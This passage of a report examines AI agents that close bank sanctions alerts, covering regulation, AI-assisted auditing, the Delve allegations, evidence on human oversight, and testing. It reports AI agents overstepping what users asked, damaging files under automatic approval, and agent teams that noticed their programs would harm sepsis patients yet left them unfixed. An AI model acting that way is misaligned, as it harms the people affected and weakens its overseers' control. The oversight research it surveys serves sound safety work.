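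MAS had published a draft in November 2025. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) describes the same division into oversight, risk management systems, life cycle controls, and the staff and skills a bank needs. The draft included human oversight among the life cycle controls, along with testing, monitoring and change management. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) explains that MAS wanted firms to apply these controls in proportion to the risk. Under this approach, an agent that can release payments to sanctioned people should get much closer supervision than one that drafts summaries, but the bank first judges how close.

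MAS guidelines aren't law, and breaking them isn't an offence, but MAS considers how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's risk. That gives them more force than the OCC's framework, which sets no expectations for banks. A bank that deploys an agent today has almost two years before the life cycle controls apply, which is slow for technology that changes this fast.

### The three places compared

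| | Can the agent close the alert alone? | Main terms | Where a person has to be involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes | Reasonable care over controls, a responsible senior manager and, at larger banks, independent validation | Deciding whether to report a suspicion that staff have raised, and reviewing significant automated decisions that people contest |
| EU, from July 2027 | Probably, for an existing customer's payment | The bank approves the detection criteria and keeps a record of each assessment | Taking on or dropping a customer, one-off transactions, and changes to customer checks |
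| Singapore | Probably | Controls in proportion to the risk, in stages until October 2028 | Wherever the bank's own assessment of the risk calls for it |

A bank that wanted one policy for all three branches could let the agent close alerts about existing customers' payments, record its reasons each time, and send anything on the EU's list to a person. The bank would also need independent tests of the agent, because supervisors in London and Singapore are likely to ask for them.

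### Most of these rules protect the customer who is refused

Suppose the agent reviews 10,000 alerts a month, closes 9,700 and escalates 300. If the bank blocks payments or closes accounts because of the 300 escalated alerts, the customers may have a right to an explanation and a human review. The law therefore tends to provide for human review of the alerts the agent escalates, although its most dangerous mistakes, missing sanctioned people, are all among the 9,700 it closes.

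There are good reasons to protect refused customers. Losing a bank account can stop someone from receiving wages or paying rent, and the bank may have refused them only because they share a name with a criminal. Refused customers are also easy to identify, so if the law gives them a right, some of them will probably use it. By contrast, people harmed by a launderer the bank missed, such as the victims of the original fraud, usually never learn which bank let the money through.

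The EU's list is partly an exception, because it requires a person to be involved in decisions to accept customers as well as refuse them, and to relax checks as well as tighten them. This protects the public from lenient mistakes at the start of a relationship. But once a customer has an account, the agent can probably clear alerts about them for years with no human review.

The imbalance also gives banks a reason to make the agent more lenient. If a blocked payment leads to a human review, an explanation and perhaps a complaint, while a cleared one costs nothing, a bank can save money by setting the agent to clear doubtful cases. Fines for clearing payments that should have been blocked discourage this, but they apply only to the errors that someone discovers.

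Requiring a person to read every alert before the agent closes it would take away most of the agent's benefit, and it might not catch many more offenders if the reviewers were rushed. It would also be an odd point at which to require a human, because software already passes most payments without raising an alert. OCBC's analysts investigate only a tiny share of the cases that its model scores. A bank could avoid much of the extra work by generating fewer alerts. If it raised its matching threshold from 85% to 90%, it could obey the rule and still send the Volkonin payment without human review, because the payment would no longer trigger an alert.

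## Who answers when AI does the auditor's work?

When an agent closes an alert that no employee reads, the first person to examine the decision may be an auditor, months later. Auditors test the bank's other controls, and people outside the bank rely on their reports. Investors can't open the bank's files, so they are unlikely to notice a faulty audit. If the auditor also hands the work to AI, the same kind of mistake could get past both the control and the audit.

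A bank's external auditor gives an opinion on its accounts, its internal auditors test its controls for the board, and other accounting firms may certify the security of its suppliers. The external auditor is probably the least likely to find the Volkonin payment, because its opinion covers only errors large enough to matter to investors. A $6 million penalty hardly shows in the accounts of a bank that earns $10 billion a year, so a clean opinion is poor evidence that the bank's sanctions screening works. But a bank may have to set money aside for a penalty the size of Bank of America's, and the auditor then has to judge whether it set aside enough.

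### What external auditors must do themselves

An engagement partner leads each audit, supervises the work and takes responsibility for it. Auditing standards require auditors to obtain enough relevant and reliable evidence to support their opinion. If an AI tool drafts a conclusion, the partner has to decide whether the evidence supports it, as they would with a junior colleague's draft.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. It amended its standards to cover "technology-assisted analysis", which means using software, with or without AI, to analyse electronic information (PCAOB, 2024). The PCAOB says its oversight work had found auditors breaking the existing standards in some of the areas the amendments cover. According to Deloitte's *PCAOB Clarifies Requirements Related to Use of Technology-Assisted Analysis* (2024), the changes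 aim to reduce the risk that auditors sign an opinion without enough evidence. They apply to financial years beginning from mid-December 2025, so most of the first opinions under them will appear in early 2027.

Under the amended standards, an auditor who uses software to pick out unusual items must determine whether those items point to errors in the accounts or weaknesses in the controls. The auditor must also evaluate the reliability of outside information that the client passes on, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order in the Federal Register explains. For example, if a client supplied a file of statements from another bank, the software would process it normally even if someone at the client had altered the balances.

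An AI tool can analyse every transaction without testing them all. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Rules for Auditors on Technology-Aided Analysis*, a "test of details" means carrying out procedures that suit the audit's objectives on each item selected. A tool that gives each of 2 million payments a risk score probably hasn't tested any of them in this sense. Someone still has to compare at least some of the payments with invoices, contracts or other records.

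### What Britain's largest audit firms had measured

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, asked the six largest audit firms how they approve automated tools and monitor them afterwards. KPMG, for example, already had a tool that scanned millions of entries for anomalies, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025).

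The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) reports "no formal monitoring" by the firms to quantify how the tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many audit teams used their more popular tools, and typically did so to manage software licences. The FRC gathered this information in 2024, so the firms' monitoring may have improved since. The FRC did not find that the tools made audits worse, but a firm that hasn't measured their effect can't show that they improved its audits.

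All six firms tested tools before releasing them, but only two recorded a tool's limitations in the approval documents. Most retested a tool only when it changed, and they generally relied on the employee in charge of the tool to notice the change. This may work for software the firm wrote itself, but it is less reliable for a rented language model, which its provider can alter without notice. One firm required a new test at least every three years, a very long time for such a model. The firms acknowledged that their procedures might not cover the additional risks of AI and were planning changes.

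Alongside the review, the FRC published guidance on how auditors should document tools that use AI. A firm can keep general evidence about a tool centrally, but each audit file has to record how the team used the tool.

### An AI tool that chooses what the auditor tests

In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative and agentic AI, the first from any audit regulator. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that regulatory accountability doesn't change and that "the human auditor is always accountable". The FRC has also announced a sandbox where firms can test tools with its input, according to the law firm RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI*.

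The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers three risks to audit quality: the tool's output may be wrong, the auditor may misuse a correct output, or the firm's audit method may break the standards even though the tool works as intended. In *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), the professional body ICAEW advises auditors to start with the guidance's worked examples. This is good advice because the examples show how little human reading the FRC may accept.

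In one example, a language model summarises a company's board minutes. The auditor still has to read the minutes, so the tool mainly helps the auditor decide where to concentrate. In the other, an AI tool selects the sales contracts the auditor will test. It divides each contract into labelled passages and extracts terms that may signal a risk, such as refunds or bonuses. It then evaluates the terms that need judgement, for example to determine whether the company has promised several separate things, and calculates a risk score. The auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold.

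Nobody has to check each contract's score. The tool flags low-confidence cases for a person to review, and the auditor considers whether the overall result fits what the team knows about the company. The FRC therefore treats the tool's performance in testing as "a good proxy" for its performance in real audits.

This holds only if the client's contracts resemble the ones in the test. Suppose the tool scores 3,000 contracts and selects 90. One of the unselected contracts lets the customer return the goods, but the model doesn't recognise the wording, so the tool gives it a low score without flagging it for review. The auditor never reads it, just as nobody at the bank read the Volkonin file. The FRC's hypothetical firm trains auditors to watch for signs of trouble in the contracts the tool didn't select, but they would have to spot those signs while reading only the 90 selected contracts.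 A small random sample of low-scoring contracts would be a better check. The FRC's example doesn't require one, although the auditor's other work on revenue might include it.

The FRC reasonably argues for accepting some mistakes by the tool, since traditional sampling also misses things and an imperfect tool may still leave less risk than the procedure it replaces. But a firm can rely on this argument only if it has compared the tool with that procedure, which the six largest firms hadn't done.

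### Who can sue an auditor?

A company can sue its auditor for breach of contract or negligence. In a negligence case, the court asks roughly whether the auditor did what a reasonably competent auditor would have done, and it relies heavily on auditing standards to decide. Using AI doesn't change that test. The law firm DAC Beachcroft lists several ways auditors could fall short, including relying on AI output without adequate review and failing to follow up anomalies that the AI identifies.

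Investors have a harder time holding auditors liable. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), a company bought shares in another, took it over, and then claimed that the target's audited accounts had overstated its profits. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed no duty of care to investors who used the accounts to decide whether to buy shares. In the US, New York generally requires the investor to have a relationship with the auditor that is close to a contract, while many other states also protect a limited group of people who the auditor knows will rely on its work.

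US investors can also sue under federal securities law. To win a fraud claim, they usually have to show that the auditor knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. If they bought shares in a public offering and the auditor's report was in the offering documents, the auditor may have to prove that it made a reasonable investigation. An audit firm that relied on an AI tool would then have to defend how it tested and supervised the tool.

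Such suits are usually difficult, but investors have recently had some success. Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026) reports that Deloitte agreed to pay Scana shareholders $34 million over its audits for an abandoned nuclear project. KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank's parent a clean opinion two weeks before the bank failed in 2023. In August 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss investors' claims against KPMG (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion to Amend the Complaint*, 2026). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't establish that the firm did anything wrong.

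Another ruling, about an ordinary audit, may matter more for AI. In December 2025 a federal judge in Delaware let investors pursue a fraud claim over a clean opinion by the audit firm BDO, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The claim relied on *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court case holding that a sincere opinion can still mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. Auditors state in their reports that they followed the PCAOB's standards. If an AI tool did much of the work and nobody reviewed it properly, investors could argue that the report was misleading even though the partner believed the accounts were right. In a fraud case, they would still have to show that the auditor was at least reckless.

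An audit firm may find it harder than a software vendor to limit its liability. In Britain, shareholders must approve any agreement to limit an auditor's liability, and the limit can't reduce what the auditor pays below a fair and reasonable amount. If the AI tool's vendor limits its own liability to a year's fees, the audit firm bears the rest of the loss.

### When internal audit uses the same model

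Internal auditors need independence from the people whose work they test. Under their professional standards, auditors are presumed not to be objective about an activity they were responsible for within the past year. That rule applies only to people, so a bank could follow it even if its compliance department and its internal auditors used the same language model. The audit might then repeat the control's mistakes.

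Suppose the agent closes 9,700 alerts in a month, 50 of them wrongly, an error rate of about 0.5%. Internal audit reviews all 9,700 with another agent built on the same model, and that agent accepts the bad reasoning in 45 of the 50 cases. The audit committee learns of 5 errors, a rate of 0.05%. If people instead reviewed 200 closures chosen at random and recognised every mistake in them, they would find one error on average, which matches the true rate of 0.5%. But they would have about a 36% chance of finding no errors, so the bank would need a larger sample or several months of results. The AI's review would still understate the error rate by a factor of ten, however many months it covered.

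The FRC is more optimistic about AI reviewing AI. It points out that different models may have different biases, and that even the same model can usefully review its own output if its instructions give it different priorities. This is plausible for oversights. If the first agent missed a date, a second one instructed to check every date may find it. New instructions help less when the model can't recognise a name in an unfamiliar script. The FRC was also describing a safeguard inside an auditor's own tool, which has to meet a lower standard than an independent audit of a control.

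The problem can extend to the external auditor, who may use some of the internal auditors' work. US rules bar an audit firm from auditing a listed company if it also does the company's internal audit or designs its financial information systems. These rules cover relationships between firms, so they wouldn't normally prevent the bank and its auditor from renting the same model. An audit committee should therefore ask its internal and external auditors which models they use, as well as whom they work for.

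The OCC lists internal audit among the ways to show that an AI system's controls work, but a bank can't get that assurance from auditors who only rerun the model. At least some auditors have to judge cases themselves, preferably before they see the AI's answer.

### The allegations against Delve

A bank that buys an AI agent will probably ask the vendor for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's controls over areas such as security and privacy. Software companies now automate much of the preparation for these reports.

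Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, advertised that its AI could make companies compliant in days instead of months. In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of its clients, accused it in *Delve* (2026) of faking much of the work. The post alleged that the company wrote auditors' conclusions for them and supplied minutes of board meetings that had never happened. It also alleged that nearly all of Delve's recent clients went through two audit firms, and that the auditors Delve used approved reports without properly checking them. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the allegation that some conclusions existed before the observation period ended, the months over which an auditor is supposed to see the controls working.

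Delve denied the allegations, saying that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign using fabricated claims and out-of-context data. He also acknowledged that Delve had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. The company offered customers free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and halted automation that interacted with audits.

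By early April, Delve had left the start-up programme Y Combinator. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, called this a removal, while Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar called it "parting ways". The split doesn't prove the allegations. The accounting commentator Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, thought they were specific enough to take seriously but hadn't verified them.

We may also learn little about AI from this case. DeepDelver alleged that the product contained hardly any, and that customers mostly clicked through forms Delve had already filled in. Kaushik disputed this and pointed to more than 600 automated tests. If DeepDelver is right, the promise of AI mattered more than the AI itself, because the promise gave customers a reason to believe that a large job could take so little work.

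Delve's defence raises the right question about who is responsible for what. A software seller can collect evidence and offer templates, and should answer for its promises and any evidence it invents. But only a licensed accounting firm can conduct a SOC 2 examination, as Oliver explains, so that firm has to choose the tests, judge the evidence and answer for the opinion. If the auditors did this, Delve is right that the opinions were theirs, but if Delve wrote the conclusions and the auditors only signed them, both would be to blame.

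The company that gets the certificate also has to be honest about its security. DeepDelver admits that the author's employer knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it didn't have time to rewrite them. The post also describes Delve offering a SOC 2 report, a second security certification and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by specialists) for $6,000. Even if the certifications had been free, that would have left $30 an hour for the penetration test, which should have made any buyer suspicious.

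Customers who rely on a certificate can still be harmed if it is worthless. LiteLLM, which obtained certifications through Delve, moved to another provider and auditor after malware compromised its software, according to AIChief's *AI Gateway LiteLLM Cuts Ties with Controversial Delve*. The malware doesn't show that the certifications were false, since a well-run company can also be attacked. *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, blames Delve for a breach at the AI company Mercor, but the class action it describes accuses Mercor itself of failing to maintain basic protections. A court may therefore examine what the certified company did, regardless of who signed its certificate.

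Lazzarotti, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis, argues that companies shouldn't treat SOC 2 reports as a box to tick when they choose vendors. A bank buying an alert-clearing agent would still need to test the agent even if the report were honest, because a vendor can protect its customers' data well and still sell them an agent that misreads names.

### Does testing everything raise the standard of care?

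Auditors sample because they can't read everything. Suppose a company's ledger has a million entries and 100 of them are false. If an auditor checks 250 entries chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is about 2.5%. Suppose an AI tool then scores the whole ledger and flags 5,000 entries, including 70 of the false ones. If the auditor checks 250 of the flagged entries at random, the chance rises to about 97%. In practice, auditors already concentrate on large and unusual entries, so the improvement would be smaller.

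An advantage like this could eventually lead a court to decide that a competent auditor has to use such a tool. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have warned the crews. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

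A claimant would struggle to make that argument about audits today. The radio's benefit was obvious, but the largest British firms hadn't measured whether their tools improved audits. The FRC also warns that an AI analysis of every item may be less conclusive about each one than traditional testing. And auditors promise only reasonable assurance, so a missed entry wouldn't prove negligence even if every firm used AI.

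The standard is likely to rise sooner for firms that already use these tools. In the example, 4,750 flagged entries remain unread, and about 66 of them are false. Before the firm had the tool, it could say that nothing had drawn its attention to those entries, but now it has a recorded warning about each one. The PCAOB doesn't let an auditor ignore flagged items, so the firm would need a good reason for reading only 250, such as evidence that the rest had an innocent explanation.

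This could tempt a firm to raise the threshold until the tool flags only as many entries as its staff can read. A higher threshold is legitimate if the firm tests the entries that are no longer flagged. A firm that raises it only to avoid creating a record loses much of the tool's benefit, and the documents explaining that choice could look worse in court than the unread warnings would have.

Small audit firms have a better excuse for continuing to sample, at least until good tools become cheap and easy to test. The bank has less excuse, because it holds all the records and has to obey sanctions law on every payment, while an auditor visits for part of the year and looks for errors that matter to the accounts. If software can search a year of closed alerts for customers whose old address matches the sanctions list, the bank should run that search long before its auditor arrives.

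## What oversight works, and how can a firm prove it later?

A search of closed alerts finds a miss only after the money has gone. To stop the payment, a bank might have an analyst approve every closure. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) criticises this kind of safeguard. It surveys 41 policies and concludes that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can then make a faulty algorithm look safe and let its vendor and user avoid responsibility. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

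Banks and regulators have begun to share this concern. Bank leaders worry that bored employees will overlook an AI's mistakes because it is usually right, according to Crosman's *Another potential AI problem* (2026). Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, think retaining overall accountability is more important than keeping a human in the loop.

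### How often people catch an AI's mistakes

Anthropic ran one of the largest recent tests of oversight, and it has an interest in the result. It makes Claude Code, a programming agent that used to ask users to approve commands one by one. Anthropic wanted to replace most of these requests with an automated check, so it hired 1,053 professional testers and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each tester's session. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers caught 13.6% of these commands and the automated check blocked 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

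The testers blocked only 6 commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a bank analyst might be more careful. Anthropic also found that its real users approve 97% of requests, but this is weak evidence of careless review because most commands are harmless, just as most sanctions alerts are false.

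People also miss errors when they seem to be trying. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the task's rules. The agent made this last kind of error about Volkonin when it read both addresses correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

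After the first three tables, participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each, which is as long as an analyst has for each closure when approving 600 a day. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. Participants rejected fewer wrong figures when they had to supply the right ones. A bank creates the same incentive if an analyst can approve a closure with one click but has to write a page of reasons to escalate it. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures.

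Expertise makes people less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. In the 2025 randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower than the others. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

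None of these people were clearing sanctions alerts. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A bank can measure the bias in its own staff by showing them some wrong recommendations and counting how many they approve.

Changing how or when people see an AI's advice can also reduce automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes earlier research which found that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors worked with advice that was wrong in half the cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, based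 on the judgements of three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. A bank could show its analysts similar ratings, though they might then trust a green one too much.

### In the loop or on the loop?

Suppose a bank's agent reviews 10,000 alerts a month and wants to close 9,700 of them. If a person must approve each closure and takes 12 minutes to read the file, the bank needs 1,940 hours of work a month, or about 12 full-time analysts. One analyst could approve them all by spending 48 seconds on each file. A bank that employs only one or two people to approve these closures has therefore chosen a staffing level at which most of the files will go unread.

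Asking for more approvals can make the outcome worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who reads each of five requests carefully with one who has reached the three-hundredth routine request and keeps clicking "approve". Its results come from a model of fatigue rather than from observing people, but Anthropic's testers also got worse as the requests added up. Other users stop reviewing altogether. In 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files, inadequate user review contributed to 105, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In 80 of those, the agent had run with automatic approval.

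A human on the loop monitors totals instead of reviewing individual files. Suppose a model change cuts the agent's escalations from 300 a month to 120, or from about ten a day to four. If escalations normally arrive at random, then at the usual rate the bank would see a day with four or fewer about once a month, but a two-day total of eight or fewer only about 1 time in 500. Someone who compares each day with the usual figure could be fairly sure by the second day that something had changed, but they couldn't recover the payments the agent had already released.

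They would also miss a narrow fault. If the agent stopped recognising one transliteration pattern that accounts for eight true matches a year, its annual escalations would fall from 3,600 to 3,592. The person in the loop might at least see one of those eight files. But if analysts caught the agent's mistakes as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, they would catch about one of the eight.

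People pay more attention when the question is worth their time. Claude Code's users rejected 3% of individual requests, but 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. Experienced users of AI agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This suggests that a bank should give its analysts a few hundred difficult files to read properly, and have senior compliance staff examine the rules the agent follows when it closes the rest.

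The rules have to decide some cases in advance, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated agent that sometimes did more than they had asked. One group decided whether to approve each action, and let through about 40% of those that went too far. Another group first wrote standing rules, and let through about 60%. Most of their rules told the agent to ask each time, and people then approved its requests.

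### Limits that don't depend on attention

A bank can write rules that software enforces whether or not anyone is watching. Claude Code has a category of actions that its automated check is designed never to approve, such as sending a user's passwords to an outside address. For sanctions alerts, Huyut concludes that a bank should use the open models in the test only behind a fixed check of the date of birth, and send every doubt about a name to a person. Under such a rule, the agent could not have closed the Volkonin alert on the basis of a new address alone. The bank would save less, because analysts would have to read more false alerts.

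The bank should also stop the agent from closing an alert when its searches return no records, because an empty result may mean either that the customer has no history or that the database is down. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested language models on 1,247 computer security alerts, where, as with sanctions alerts, most of the work is dismissing false ones. The agents often dismissed real attacks when their searches had returned no records.

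Other limits can depend on the consequences of a mistake, in line with the OCC's advice to examiners to rank AI systems by what happens if they fail. For example, the bank could let the agent release payments of up to $5,000 and require it to send larger ones to an analyst. But Volkonin could then receive his $40,000 in 20 instalments of $2,000. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. The limit should therefore apply to the total the agent releases to a payee, including payments to payees with similar names.

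Releasing the agent in stages limits the harm from faults the bank hasn't thought of. The agent can first run silently alongside the analysts, without the power to close alerts. The bank can then let it close one kind of alert, such as those where the dates of birth are at least five years apart, and add others as it passes tests. Suppose a fault makes the agent wrongly close 1 alert in 200. If it handles 5% of the bank's closures, it makes two or three of these mistakes a month, compared with about 49 if it handles all of them. The bank should set the pass mark for each stage in advance, because a manager who has promised savings will be tempted to lower it.

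### Testing again, and stopping

A test result applies only to the system the bank tested. The bank needs to repeat the tests whenever anyone changes the model, its instructions, the list data or the format of the payments. It also needs to run a small set of them every day in case the provider changes the model without notice. Without these tests a fault can last a long time, as it did at TradeStation, which went a year without working controls.

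The tests should use cases with known answers where possible, such as a made-up payment to someone on the sanctions list. If a bank instead asks people whether the agent's reasoning looks acceptable, the answers may depend as much on the people as on the agent. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people judged 60 test cases from an application built on a language model, without seeing the automated test's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 83% of the cases, but one agreed with the automated test on only 67% and the other on only 63%.

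A failed test should also have an automatic consequence. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Similarly, a bank could withdraw an agent's permission to close alerts as soon as the agent closes a planted true match, and restore it only when someone has found the cause.

US examiners already ask banks whether they can shut an AI system down, who has the authority to do it, and what the backup plan is, according to Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026). A stop switch is little use without people to take over. At 10,000 alerts a month, about 480 arrive each working day, and an analyst who reads them properly can clear 40 a day. If the bank has kept three analysts, its backlog grows by about 360 alerts a day, and after two weeks it is holding up thousands of payments, nearly all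 of them legitimate. Managers would then face great pressure to switch the agent back on. The bank needs either trained staff it can call on or a written decision about which payments will wait.

Analysts who only approve an agent's work may also lose the skill to do it themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends regular practice without AI and rotating people between assisted and unassisted work. If a bank also gives the unassisted analysts planted matches, it can measure how many true matches people miss, which is the human baseline that US prosecutors ask about.

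Switching the agent off does not affect the payments it has already released. The bank has to review everything the agent has closed since the last test that would have caught the fault. That is about 2,200 closures if the bank runs the test weekly, but could be more than 116,000 if it runs the test once a year. The bank should use a different system or people for the review.

### How many closures should a bank check?

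Suppose the agent closes 100,000 alerts in a year. The bank picks 300 at random, and analysts find that all 300 closures were right. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. For any random sample of n cases with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n.

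An error rate of 1% across 100,000 closures would still mean 1,000 misses. To bring the limit down to 10 misses, the bank would have to show an error rate of no more than 0.01%, which requires a clean sample of about 30,000. (The exact figure is nearer 26,000, because the sample would be a large share of all the closures.) Reading 30,000 files at 12 minutes each would take three analysts a year.

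The calculation also assumes that the analysts recognise every mistake in the sample. If they catch only 31%, as Beck and colleagues' participants did with the hardest kind of error, checking 300 files gives only as much evidence as checking about 93 without error. The limit then rises to 3.2%, or 3,200 misses.

Random samples are poor at detecting misses because true matches are so rare. Suppose only 50 of the bank's alerts in a year are true matches to the sanctions list, and the agent wrongly closes all of them. The error rate among its closures is still only 0.05%, so a random sample of 300 closures has an 86% chance of containing no errors, and the agent would usually pass.

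Now suppose the bank plants 300 made-up payments to sanctioned people, and the agent escalates them all. By the same formula, the agent probably misses no more than 1% of true matches, or one every two years if there are 50 true matches a year. Both tests use 300 cases, but every planted case tests whether the agent can recognise a sanctioned person, while the random sample is almost all innocent customers.

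| Result | What the bank can conclude with 95% confidence | What that allows in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No errors in 300 random closures | At most about 1% of closures are wrong | Up to 1,000 misses |
| No errors in 30,000 random closures | At most about 0.01% of closures are wrong | Up to 10 misses |
| No misses in 300 planted matches | The agent misses at most about 1% of true matches | About half a miss, if there are 50 true matches |

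The third result holds only if the planted cases resemble the real ones. If the bank makes up 300 Russian names in Latin letters, it learns nothing about names in Devanagari. To get the same 1% limit for each of ten kinds of name, it needs 300 cases of each kind, or 3,000 in all. That is still little work, because an agent can process them overnight and the bank already knows the answers.

Planted cases can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to plant, so the bank still needs to read some real closures, and it will learn more by choosing doubtful ones. Suppose the agent misses 25 of the 50 true matches, and 20 of those misses are among the 5,000 closures with the highest matching scores. A random sample of 300 from those 5,000 has about a 70% chance of including a miss, compared with about 7% for a random sample of 300 from the whole year.

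### Can other agents do the checking?

A second AI system can read every closure, which analysts can't, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. In one design in the study of security alerts, one agent committed to a view of each case and another made the final decision. The two disagreed on 31 of the 1,247 alerts, and the second agent never overturned a correct view. In the designs where the model reviewed its own decision within the same context, its changes tended to overturn correct decisions. This suggests that the second system should start afresh from the customer's file.

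There is also a good reason not to show the reviewing agent the first agent's account of its work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements that language models made about other models' work on compliance tasks. A long description of the procedure made some of the models reject correct work, which would mean more false alerts for a bank's analysts. It didn't make the models miss more errors.

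Banks may also split each alert between several agents. One might compare the names, another read the documents and a third write the decision. In the Volkonin case, the second agent would see the old address on the invoice, but if its job is only to summarise documents, it might leave the problem to the others.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens. In one task, AI agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. They couldn't meet both, because catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 a patient. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. They ran each arrangement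 about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two older models, the gap was 5 points or less. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A bank therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the team's results on another task.

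The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it. In the sepsis task, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap between the team and the single agent. The link was much weaker in the news task.

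Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. Naming one agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average. When the manager also wrote a document of the safety requirements, the gain was about 32 points. This combination was the most reliable in both tasks, although with one model it closed only part of the gap in the news task.

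Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and on tasks that forced a choice between safety and cost. A bank's agents face a milder version of that choice, since every escalation takes an analyst's time. The bank could make one agent responsible for the whole alert, let it reopen the other agents' conclusions and give it a written statement of which mistakes matter most. That agent can't answer to a regulator, so a named employee still has to be responsible for the team of agents.

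### What to keep for the investigation

Years after the Volkonin payment, an investigator may ask why the bank released it and whether the bank took care. OFAC can bring a case up to ten years after a violation, and since March 2025 it has required firms to keep their records for that long. The model that closed the alert will be gone by then, so the bank can't count on rerunning it and has to save what the agent saw and did at the time.

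| Record | What the bank can show with it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, its instructions, the matching software and the sanctions list, with the time the bank downloaded the list | Which system made the decision, and whether the name was on the list it used |
| The payment message, the customer's details and every document the agent opened | What information the agent had |
| Matching thresholds and limits on the agent, with the names of the people who approved them and their reasons | That someone chose the settings deliberately, on the evidence available then |
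| The match score, the decision and the agent's stated reasons | How the agent handled this alert |
| Each approval or override, with the reviewer's name, the time taken and the documents opened | Whether the human review was real |
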